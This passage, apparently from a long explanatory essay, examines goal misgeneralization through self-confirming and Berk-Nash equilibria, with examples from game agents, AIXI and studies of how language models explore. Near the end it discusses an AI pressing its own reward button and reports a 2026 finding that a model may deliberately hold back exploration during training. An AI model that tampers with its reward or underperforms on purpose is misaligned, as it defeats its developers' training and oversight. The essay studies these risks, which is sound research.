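| Keys and chests | Keys are worth collecting for their own sake | The agent, whose keys never earned a reward | No need, since it already had the evidence |
| Apples, shields and monsters | Shields are worth collecting even without monsters | Mainly the developer, by making episodes longer | Very little |
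| Cutting down trees | Faster cutting always pays more | The agent, by cutting more slowly | Yes |
| Maze with a colored signal | Location shows which goal is right | The agent, by switching routes | Yes |

In the coin game, the coin is next to the end wall, and Langosco and colleagues note that the episode ends when the agent reaches the coin. The agent therefore never gets to test whether reaching the wall without taking the coin earns a reward. It can fall into a pit or stop halfway, but those runs earn nothing whether the reward is for the coin or for reaching the wall.

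In two other cases, exploration would have strengthened the false belief. A language model that tried options B, C and D during training would have found that they were always wrong. If the sphere agent had left its partner and tried another order, it would have learned from the penalties that the partner was right. According to Shah and colleagues, the team that built the sphere agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, which only a developer can do.

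Systems that learn from labeled examples cannot explore. Shah and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because researchers had deliberately chosen training pictures in which every wolf was in snow. The classifier received the correct label for every picture regardless of its guess, so its guesses could not change the evidence it received. The only way to expose the error was to add different pictures.

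The agents that collected keys and shields fit neither category, because both already had evidence against their apparent beliefs. The shield agent might have found a few more situations without monsters by destroying monsters faster, but longer episodes worked much better.

The tree-cutting agent is the clearest case of a learner that could have discovered its own error. It did discover it, because it was still learning when the trees ran out. Where trees could not grow back on empty land, the evidence came too late to help. The agent could have learned the same lesson earlier by trying slower cutting while there were still trees.

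The table leaves out InstructGPT's advice on stealing and ChatGPT's goblins, because the reward was not clearly correct in either case.

### A false belief that met the evidence and survived

The maze with the cheese is a counterexample to the whole approach when the cheese's position varies during training. Experience then no longer confirms the belief that going to the corner brings reward, yet agents trained with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner still used the corner as a guide, unless the region was quite large.

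A defender of the equilibrium account could reply that the agents may have learned a more complicated rule, such as "go to the region, then find the cheese", which never failed in training because all the cheese was inside the region. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these networks, which trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 area at the top right. The network went for the cheese in some mazes and for the corner in others, so it seems to pursue more than one goal. It may have been impossible to test a mixed rule like this in training, even though the agents could have tested whether reaching the corner was rewarded.

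A later experiment rules out this reply. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports training agents in a similar maze with the cheese usually in the top left corner. In a chosen share of the training levels, the cheese was elsewhere, and those levels came from the same generator later used for testing. When that share was 1 percent, the agents had trained on the same kind of levels as those in the test, yet they still tended to go to the corner. The failure disappeared only when the share reached about 10 percent.

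One explanation is that networks have built-in preferences for some features. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the experiment in which an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line. It traces the preference to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the agent happened to use to detect its target. Changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, could produce an agent that preferred shape instead.

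Such preferences can decide between two goals that fit the data equally well, but they cannot explain why an agent keeps a goal that its data contradict, at least if they work like a Bayesian's initial beliefs. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with odds of a million to one that the reward is for reaching the corner, and the game gives the wrong reward one time in ten. Each unrewarded visit to a corner without cheese is then nine times as probable if the reward is for the cheese, so seven such visits are enough to reverse the odds. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of levels, the learner would need about 700 levels to collect them.

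The better explanation is that rare failures put little pressure on the agent to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere if the proxy fails rarely enough. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, and let the highest possible reward in a level be 1. The proxy policy loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training can stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score, it can therefore stop at this one when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

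With $\alpha$ at 1 percent, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average. A Bayesian learner treats each of those failures as strong evidence against the corner. In ordinary training, each failure changes the parameters only a little, and the other 99 percent of levels still reward going to the corner. The theorem shows that training can end up with the proxy, but not that it will. That probably depends on the network's built-in preferences, so the two explanations work together. A preference first leads the agent to the corner, and the failures are then too rare to change its behavior.

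The share of contrary levels needed to prevent the failure varies by task. It was about 10 percent for the corner task and for a version of the game with keys and chests, but only about 1 percent for a maze where the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese. Much longer training lowered that last figure slightly. A developer who finds a few levels with moved cheese in the training set therefore cannot assume that the agent has learned from them.

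## When does a learner have a reason to explore?

A greedy learner stays out of the side tunnel because it compares only the rewards it expects from the next run. A learner that plans ahead also considers what it could learn from a trial, since that knowledge may improve many later choices. The learner in this section is an idealized agent that holds explicit beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and works out the best plan. Real networks are not built this way, but if this agent has no reason to explore, we can hardly expect a cruder one to explore.

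### The value of a trial

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 0.5 in every period. An untried action gives either 1 in every period, with probability 0.3, or 0 in every period. The learner can find out which by trying it once, and can then go back to the known action.

Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on the learner's discount factor, $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. A payoff $t$ periods ahead counts $\delta^t$ times as much as the same payoff now, so a learner with $\delta = 0$ ignores future payoffs.

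If each plan's value is expressed as an average per period, with later periods discounted in this way, staying with the known action is worth 0.5. Trying the other one is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times (\delta \times 0.5) = 0.3 + 0.35\,\delta,$$

because a learner that is unlucky gets nothing for one period and 0.5 from then on. This is more than 0.5 if $\delta$ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. A learner that ignores the future sees only 0.3 against 0.5 and never tries.

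Now suppose a bad outcome is irreversible and yields 0 forever. The second term disappears, and the trial is worth 0.3 no matter how patient the learner is. Patience helped earlier only because the learner could return to the known action after a failure. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which a trial breaks even.

| Discount factor | If the learner can go back | If failure is permanent |
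|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50% |

In intermediate cases, a failed trial leaves the learner stuck only some of the time. A sufficiently patient learner will then still try the action with a 30 percent chance of success if the risk of getting stuck after a failure is below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

The same reasoning applies to the version of the coin game with a second coin in a side tunnel. The learner expects 7 points from the main route and 1.8 from the tunnel, so it expects to give up 5.2 points by exploring the tunnel. It believes there is an 18 percent chance that the tunnel leads to a reward. If it does, the learner would know that coins give reward, and it would earn 9 points instead of 7 on every later run. The expected gain is therefore 0.36 points per run, which makes up for the loss if at least 15 more runs follow, and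 training usually lasts for many thousands.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does not make this calculation. Its discount factor usually applies within a run, so the agent gets no credit for information that helps only in later runs. It explores mostly because designers build randomness into its choices, such as an occasional random move or, in a language model, some variety in the sampled answers.

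### Patience makes traps rarer

Trying an action once rarely shows how good it is, because results are usually noisy. Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, give an example with a safe action that always yields 2 and a risky one that yields either 3 or 0. The risky action may yield 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5, or five times in six, for an average of 2.5. The safe action reveals nothing about the risky one, so a learner that switches to the safe action keeps the same beliefs and never switches back.

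Battigalli and Lanzani show that the learner keeps taking the risky action until the probability it assigns to the action being poor passes a threshold. For a learner that ignores the future, the threshold is 50 percent. More patient learners have higher thresholds, but bad luck can still make them abandon a good action. Each payoff of 0 triples the odds that the action is poor, and each payoff of 3 multiplies those odds by 0.6. If the action is in fact good, a learner that starts at even odds and gives up when the odds that it is poor exceed four to one will give up after two zeros at the start, and its chance of ever giving up is about 15 percent. If it instead continues until the odds exceed a hundred to one, that chance is below 1 percent but still above zero.

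Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) prove in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* that, under fairly mild conditions, even a patient learner settles on a self-confirming equilibrium. The patient learner's final action is one that a learner with the same beliefs but no interest in the future would also choose.

A Bayesian learner's incentive to experiment fades over time. Its expected future probability for any hypothesis equals its current one, because if it expected its beliefs to move in a particular direction, it would already have moved them. By the martingale convergence theorem, its beliefs must therefore eventually settle. Once they have, the learner gains no new information from the actions it keeps taking, so its only reason to take them is their immediate payoff. If it expected a higher immediate payoff from another action, it could do better by switching to that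 action permanently.

An older theorem seems to suggest the opposite. In their 1993 paper *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine study large populations of players with limited lifetimes. Players are randomly matched to play a game, and each learns only from what happens in their own matches. New players, who initially rule nothing out, replace those who die. When lives are long, the population's behavior is close to a self-confirming equilibrium. When players are also very patient, they experiment enough to find out whether another strategy would serve them better, so the population's behavior is close to a Nash equilibrium.

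The two results are compatible because Fudenberg and Levine let the discount factor approach 1, while Battigalli and colleagues hold it fixed. If everyone in a population faces the risky action from the example and gives up at odds of four to one, about 15 percent of them end up wrongly avoiding a good action. This share shrinks toward zero as members become more patient, but at any fixed discount factor below 1 some stay trapped. A population also keeps receiving newcomers who still have reasons to explore, whereas a single learner eventually has none left. A developer who trains one system could get one that stays trapped, even if most such systems would have turned out well.

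### Unknown odds

Patience is not the only trait that matters. Battigalli and colleagues show that aversion to ambiguity also tends to discourage experimenting.

In one example, a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are yellow or green. The learner bets on black or yellow, and wins 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is that color. It thinks yellow is equally likely to make up two thirds of the balls, one third or none. It therefore expects either bet to win a third of the time on average, but it knows the actual odds only for black.

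A learner can explore by betting on yellow once, then staying with yellow after a win or switching to black for good after a loss. If the learner is neutral toward ambiguity, the first bet doesn't lower its expected winnings, and later bets win about 41 percent of the time instead of 33. The plan is therefore worthwhile if the learner cares at all about the future.

A learner that is averse to ambiguity values a bet as

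$$\phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_{\sigma}\mu(\sigma)\,\phi\big(R(a,\sigma)\big)\Big), \qquad \phi(x) = -e^{-\lambda x},$$

where $R(a,\sigma)$ is the average payoff of bet $a$ under model $\sigma$, $\mu$ is the learner's belief and $\lambda$ measures the aversion. The formula gives extra weight to models under which the bet does badly. With $\lambda = 1$, the first bet on yellow is worth about 0.30 to the learner instead of 0.33, and the plan beats always betting on black only if the discount factor is above about 0.35. With $\lambda = 5$ the discount factor must be above 0.75, and with $\lambda = 20$ above 0.93.

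If two thirds of the balls are in fact yellow, a learner that follows the plan has a two in three chance of discovering the better bet, which it cannot discover without trying yellow. More generally, Battigalli and colleagues prove that if a neutral learner would not experiment, an averse one with the same beliefs would not either. They also show that when only one action has unknown odds, aversion does not change which actions can be self-confirming. It only makes the learner more likely to end up with a bad one.

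Someone who dislikes ambiguity should be keen to get rid of it, and Battigalli and colleagues agree that such a learner would typically pay more for the answer if it were for sale, for instance if there were someone to ask. In these problems, though, the only way to learn is to take the action whose odds are unknown. Battigalli and colleagues cite experiments that Anderson published in 2012, in which people experimented less than their willingness to pay for information would suggest.

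Caution can also help if the cautious choice happens to be informative. In another of the paper's examples, the learner can bet aggressively, bet conservatively or not bet. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad.

| Choice | Payoff in good conditions | Payoff in bad conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bet aggressively | 10 nine times in ten, otherwise 0 | 0 nine times in ten, otherwise 10 |
| Bet conservatively | 5 | 4 |
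| Do not bet | 4.2 | 4.2 |

If a neutral learner ignores the future, it bets aggressively because it expects 5 points. Even when conditions are good, it has a one in ten chance of getting 0, after which it thinks conditions are probably bad, stops betting and never finds out that they are good. A moderately averse learner bets conservatively, learns at once from its payoff of 5 that conditions are good, and bets aggressively from then on. Battigalli and colleagues doubt that this situation is common in practice, because it requires the most informative choice to differ from the one with the most uncertain odds.

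### A threat that the agent never tests

So far the learner has compared only a few hypotheses. Considering more would not necessarily make it harder to trap. The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate and then plans as well as possible. No computer can run it exactly, but it serves as a model of an ideal learner.

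*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even AIXI can get stuck on almost any policy if it starts with the wrong beliefs. The paper constructs a "dogmatic prior" that, for a chosen policy $\pi$, assigns high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows $\pi$ but gives zero reward forever after any deviation.

The argument needs only a little arithmetic. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$, and let the agent's belief in the threat be $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent sure that deviating means permanent ruin. Deviating can then be worth at most

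$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.0099,$$

even if it would bring the highest possible reward whenever the threat is false. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from doing so. While it obeys, the threatening environment and the normal one predict exactly the same observations, so its belief in the threat never moves from 99 percent.

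The agent gives every computable environment some probability, so it has not ruled out the true one, but it never takes the action that would provide evidence for it. The resulting behavior can be worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that should predict a sequence of zeros and ones but sticks to a policy that gets only every third one right.

Patience makes this worse. According to Leike and Hutter, an agent that looks only one step ahead learns the prediction task, because no threat about the future can deter it. They also note an exception for a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to any situation from any other. A Bayesian agent there eventually acts optimally if its planning horizon also grows without limit. As in the simple calculation, the chance to undo a mistake gives a patient learner a reason to try something new.

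Leike and Hutter designed these priors to cause problems and call them unnatural. But they point out that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior, so requiring a natural prior is not enough to dismiss the result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to agents whose overall prediction need not be among the environments they consider.

### The price of a guarantee

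An agent could escape every trap of this kind by never ceasing to explore. Researchers call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any policy could from its current position. This standard is modest enough that an agent in an inescapable pit meets it, because no other policy would do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this modest guarantee is dangerous. They assume that the true environment never lets an agent receive close to the highest possible reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent then ends up, with probability 1, either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, incapacitation would mean losing much of its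 freedom to act.

The proof starts by showing that the agent must keep trying every course of action forever to be optimal in every environment. Suppose it tries one ten times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but an eleventh attempt there would bring the highest reward forever. The agent would behave the same way in that environment and miss the reward. It must therefore keep repeating dangerous courses of action too. If one has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 percent.

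Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The theorem does not say how soon disaster comes, and it applies only to agents with a guarantee for every computable environment. Designers who know more about the environment can settle for less. AIXI has no such guarantee and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. In their example, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. The agent's discount factor is 0.9. At the start, there is a 25 percent chance that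 the second action already pays, so by the formula used earlier a single trial is worth

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

which is more than 0.5. Now suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will ever pay is down to 1 in 103, far below the 9 percent that would justify another trial. The agent never tries again, and if the action starts paying at step 200, it will not find out.

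An ideal agent in a dangerous world must therefore risk either a lasting error or destroying itself, unless it can learn from someone else. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Knowledge that pays only after training

Simulated training removes most of the danger. When the coin agent falls into a pit, the run ends and another begins, so even a fatal mistake does it little harm. A patient learner that counted rewards across all its training runs would then have good reason to explore the tunnel, but only because of the better rewards it might earn later in training.

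Suppose the tunnel game is changed so that enemies move into the tunnel, and the learner reaches the coin there only 60 percent of the time instead of 90. The main route, which leads to both the wall and a coin, still succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the reward is for collecting coins, the tunnel is worth 6 points on average and the main route 7. If the reward is for reaching the wall, the tunnel is worth nothing and the main route is still worth 7. The main route is therefore the best choice in training under either hypothesis.

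Reaching the tunnel coin would still reveal which hypothesis is true. But the learner estimates that the trip would reduce its reward by 5.8 points, and knowing the answer would not change what it should do on any later training run. A learner that counts only training reward should never make the trip, even if it is perfectly patient and has a million runs left. Staying away is correct by its own standard, since it already gets as much training reward as it can.

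Knowing the answer becomes valuable after training. In a level with time to reach only the coin or the wall, the learner goes to the wall and expects 8 points, as before. It would expect 10 if it knew the answer. A trip down the tunnel has a 60 percent chance of revealing the answer, so the trip is worth 1.2 points for each such level the learner will face. If the learner gave those levels the same weight as training runs, five of them would justify the trip.

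Leike and Hutter say an agent has a "finite lifetime" if it gives no weight to reward after a certain date. A learner that counts only training reward has a finite lifetime that ends when training does. More patience cannot help it, because patience only changes how it weighs rewards within that lifetime.

The original coin game has no tunnel, so it offers no way to test the belief. Adding a test would not by itself give such a learner a reason to use it. Suppose every training level had a button that revealed whether the coin or the wall earned the reward, and pressing it subtracted a hundredth of a point. The learner would have no reason to press it, because the learner would run to the end of the level whatever the answer was. Moving the coin in some levels would give the learner a reason to find out, because it would then lose training reward by going to the wrong place. If the coin never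 moves, only the developer has a reason to find out, because only the developer cares what happens after training.

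## Do language models explore enough to find such errors?

Language models don't calculate the value of each trial as the ideal agent does, but they too can leave alternatives untested, both within a conversation and during reinforcement learning. Within a conversation, the learner is the model itself, which has fixed parameters and learns only from the text in its context, such as a list of its earlier choices and their results. During reinforcement learning, the learner is the training process, which scores only the outputs that the model produces.

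### Choosing among buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had models choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60 percent of the time, and each of the other four did so 40 percent of the time. The prompt explained the task and listed the results so far. The model could press any button in any round, so a lasting mistake about which was best would be one the model had chosen not to test.

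In more than 60 percent of its 500-round runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early and never returned to it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that longer runs would not help. A greedy program, which always presses the button with the highest average so far, does the same in about half of its runs. But GPT-4 was not simply greedy, since in 100-round runs it pressed the button with the highest average only about half the time.

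The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and varied the prompt in many ways, but the only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a running average for each button and a request to reason step by step. When they replaced the averages with a raw list of results, the model never pressed the best button in the second half of 12 percent of runs, compared with 3 percent with the averages.

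Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause in Google's Gemma 2 models. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried 6.5 buttons on average when they could reason first, and only about 2.5 when they could not. The researchers then had the largest model calculate which button a standard algorithm called UCB would choose. UCB adds a bonus to each button's average, with larger bonuses for buttons tried less often. The model worked out the right button 87 percent of the time. It then pressed the best button it had already tried in 58 percent of those cases, and the one it had just worked out in only 21 percent.

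The same model came close to UCB's results when the researchers had every button tried once at the start. It could use evidence well but did not gather enough of it on its own.

### Tests of newer models

More capable models still commit too early in some tasks. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built search problems with traps. In one, a model explores a tree where some branches offer good rewards early and then level off, while others start low but lead to the best rewards. With 48 queries and minimal reasoning, GPT-5 reached 63 percent of the highest possible reward, compared with 96 percent for a program a few lines long. When the researchers split the 48 queries into four runs and kept the best result, GPT-5 reached 94 percent. A single run could have made the same queries, so GPT-5 must have chosen its queries poorly in the single run.

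*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler test, in which a model repeatedly chose which of two assistants would answer an arithmetic question. One assistant was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one assistant within a few rounds, often the worse one.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) provides the clearest counterpart of a self-confirming equilibrium. Models chose among three options that always paid 75, 50 and 25, but the worst was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest". In a version about recommending clothes, the open model OLMo 3.1 chose "Highest" essentially every time and earned the lowest possible total. If it expected the other two options to pay even less, its expectations correctly predicted every payoff it received. Because the payoffs had no noise,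 trying each option once would have exposed the mistake.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was mostly not misled by the same labels and did about as well as UCB. It did much worse when the options were items of clothing and the one that looked most suitable gave the lowest reward. Warning the models that labels could mislead usually increased exploration only slightly. Adding an instruction to explore increased it a lot, but this usually reduced the models' reward when the labels were truthful. OLMo and the third model, Qwen3, also explored far more when all the rewards were negative, although the differences between options were the same, perhaps because they treat any positive number as good enough.

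A model can also state an intention to explore and then fail to do so. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets. The models mentioned exploring in 92 percent of their written reasoning, yet they kept choosing candidates similar to those already listed in the prompt. Removing the list restored exploration. The models also updated too much in response to new data, so stubborn beliefs do not explain the failure. Unlike the urn bettor, who avoids black because she expects less from it, these models seem to stay near whatever the prompt already contains.

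Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, found errors in both directions. Their models had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, with no tools and little or no reasoning. The table compares them with a scripted rule that tries small changes to its best candidate so far. Karim and Keon set how often the rule re-tests that candidate after seeing what worked, which gave the rule an advantage. The best possible candidate is worth 8.76 in both problems.

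| | Artificial problem: measurements spent re-testing | Artificial problem: value of final choice | Real protein data: measurements spent re-testing | Real protein data: value of final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
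| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the protein data, DeepSeek measured only 2.4 different candidates on average. The environment rejected most of the new candidates the models proposed, and Karim and Keon conclude that the three models that re-tested most had run out of ideas for new candidates. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing, but giving them a summary of their own measurements hardly did. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the artificial data and often relied on a single lucky reading.

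Some models search well. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) found that Opus 5 did better on most of ten mathematical test problems than Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that weighs promising points against uncertain ones. Part of Opus 5's success came from recognizing well-known functions, and its results got worse when the researchers disguised those functions.

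The models were trying to get the reward that the prompt described, so none of these failures is itself goal misgeneralization. But the failures suggest that a model with a wrong idea of its task cannot be relied on to test that idea, even when it would give up little by doing so. How often it will test the idea depends heavily on the model and the prompt, and newer models may explore better.

### How training narrows what a model tries

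*Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper from November 2026, argues that current language model agents explore only by sampling at random from a fixed range of behavior, not by improving a model of what they are investigating. Reinforcement learning usually depends on the same randomness. The training process samples several outputs, then makes those that score above average more likely and the others less likely.

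In a simplified model, each output $y$ has its own adjustable score, and a higher score gives it a higher probability $\pi(y)$. If $r(y)$ is the output's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over everything the model currently produces, an update changes the score on average in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ appears because the model gets feedback on an output only when it produces that output. Training therefore reinforces a rare output only weakly, however good it is.

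In the version of the coin game with a second coin in a side tunnel, the agent might at first take the main route in 90 percent of runs, take the tunnel in 0.1 percent, and wander uselessly in the rest.

| Behavior | Probability | Success rate | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | 90% | 70% | +0.062 |
| Tunnel | 0.1% | 90% | +0.0003 |
| Wandering | 9.9% | 0% | −0.062 |

The tunnel is the best choice, but the push toward the main route is about 230 times as strong as the push toward the tunnel. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the tunnel's probability falls even though its score rises. If each update adds the full push to each score, the tunnel's probability drops from 0.1 percent to about 0.095 percent after one update. It would keep falling to roughly 1 in 50,000 before starting to recover.

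Researchers track this narrowing with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y),$$

usually measured over the model's choice of each next word or word fragment. Entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. In a choice between two words, with natural logarithms, this would mean that the less likely word went from a probability of about 5 percent to about 1 percent. The fall feeds on itself, since a model that explores less gives training fewer alternatives to reward.

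This "entropy collapse" often comes early. *R^3* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cui and colleagues in which the collapse limited exploration and performance stopped improving too soon. Developers can easily miss the collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that each output of a collapsed model may still score highly, so developers will see the problem only if they measure variety across many outputs.

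A model should become more consistent as it learns what works, so less variety is not always a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore counts a fall in entropy as collapse only if it continues while reward has stopped rising. Its remedy is to resume training from a version saved before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus (extra reward for varied outputs). Another common remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) warns that such methods can make training unstable or limit how much reward improves. The penalty also preserves only the original model's variety, so it does little to encourage a behavior that was almost absent from the start.

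A more direct remedy is to give a bonus to final answers the model has seldom produced. One such method, described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reduced the collapse and improved accuracy.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to explore. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model on button problems, and the share of buttons it tried rose from about 40 percent to about 50 percent, after an initial fall. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share to 70 percent. In these problems, finding a better button early brings more reward later in the same run, so training rewards exploration. Exploring the side tunnel brings no such later reward if each run ends at the first coin.

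### Outputs that training never sees

Suppose a model gives a particular answer to a question with a probability of one in a million, and training samples a thousand answers to that question. The chance that this answer appears at least once is about 0.1 percent, so training will almost certainly neither reward nor penalize it. But an answer with a probability of 1 percent is nearly certain to appear.

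The rare answer resembles the black ball that the urn bettor never names. But unlike the bettor, the training process may have no estimate of the untried alternative. The answer may be rare only because the pretraining text contained nothing like it. Its probability can also change without any evidence about it, because the same parameters produce all of the model's outputs and reinforcing one affects others. The answer goes untested, as an action can in a self-confirming equilibrium, but not because of a confirmed belief.

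Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues more broadly that reward strengthens whatever ways of thinking and acting led to it, contrary to the common expectation that a sufficiently capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will pursue reward itself. An agent that never tries an action is therefore never trained toward it. Theorems that guarantee the best policy assume that the learner takes full account of every option. If people did this, anyone who would find drugs extremely rewarding would end up traveling across the world to take them, but people can refuse to try drugs. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

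Turner's main example is an AI that a human rewards, by pressing a button, for putting trash in a can. The AI may understand that pressing the button itself would produce reward, but its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, not about the button. It may also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and to care less about trash, and so leave the button alone. The equilibrium model does not fit this agent, which avoids the button because it wants something other than reward, not because it has a false belief about the untested action.

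The main reply is that the argument covers too few systems. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about the essay, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that learns how its environment works and plans ahead can predict a high reward from an action it has never taken, and take it for that reason. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses such methods, which favors Turner's argument. But a language model that reasons in words before acting may also predict what would earn reward, and this could make a previously rare action likely.

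A model gets no training toward an action it never tries, whether that action is tampering with its reward or the intended behavior in some situation. A bonus for rare outputs could bring out either. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do, because an accidental press early in training could start the habit. Researchers found in 2026 that a model may deliberately hold back exploration during training. A developer who wants more exploration therefore has to decide which untried actions the model should discover, and make sure the reward is right for them before the model finds them.

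## What happens when the learner cannot represent the truth?

Exploring helps a learner only if it can draw the right conclusion from what it finds. The diner could have, because one of the diner's hypotheses was true. Every model a misspecified learner can consider is wrong, so it may try every action many times and still settle on a false belief. The learner in this section is an agent that chooses actions and updates explicit beliefs from the results.

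### The best of the wrong models

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, worked out where such a learner can end up. They start with a measure of how badly a model fits the learner's experience. Let $Q(y \mid a)$ be the true probability of result $y$ after action $a$, and $Q_\theta(y \mid a)$ its probability according to model $\theta$. If the learner takes action $a$ with frequency $\pi(a)$, the misfit of model $\theta$ is

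$$K(\pi, \theta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_y Q(y \mid a)\, \ln \frac{Q(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of an action's results. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. The outer sum weights each action by how often the learner takes it, so wrong predictions about actions it never takes add nothing to the misfit.

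Suppose a thumbtack lands point up 60 percent of the time, but a learner considers only two possibilities, 50 percent and 90 percent. The misfit is 0.02 for the first model and 0.31 for the second. If 60 of 100 tosses land point up, Bayesian updating shifts the odds toward the 50 percent model by a factor of more than a trillion. The learner becomes practically certain of a false model because the only other model it considers fits worse.

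In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's behavior is a best reply to its belief, and the belief puts all its weight on the available models with the smallest misfit, given that behavior. The equilibrium is named after Nash and R. H. Berk, who in 1966 studied what happens to Bayesian beliefs when the model is incorrect.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner maximizes its immediate payoff and its behavior settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. Their proof adds small random variations to the payoffs. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that the same holds in many learning problems. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (2026) brings the concept closer to reinforcement learning by developing ways to compute these equilibria in Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of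 an agent whose actions affect its later situations.

A self-confirming equilibrium requires zero misfit, because a confirmed belief predicts the learner's own results exactly. Esponda and Pouzo show that every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming if one of the learner's models is true. The true model has zero misfit, so any model that ties with it for the best fit must also have zero misfit. Having a true model is sufficient but not necessary, because a learner without one may still have a model that correctly predicts the results of the actions it takes and is wrong only about the results of other actions.

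### Wrong despite trying everything

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is based on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, so the comment has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance will equal the first, apart from noise and the effect of the comment. Since a poor performance usually comes before a better one and a good performance before a worse one, the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts.

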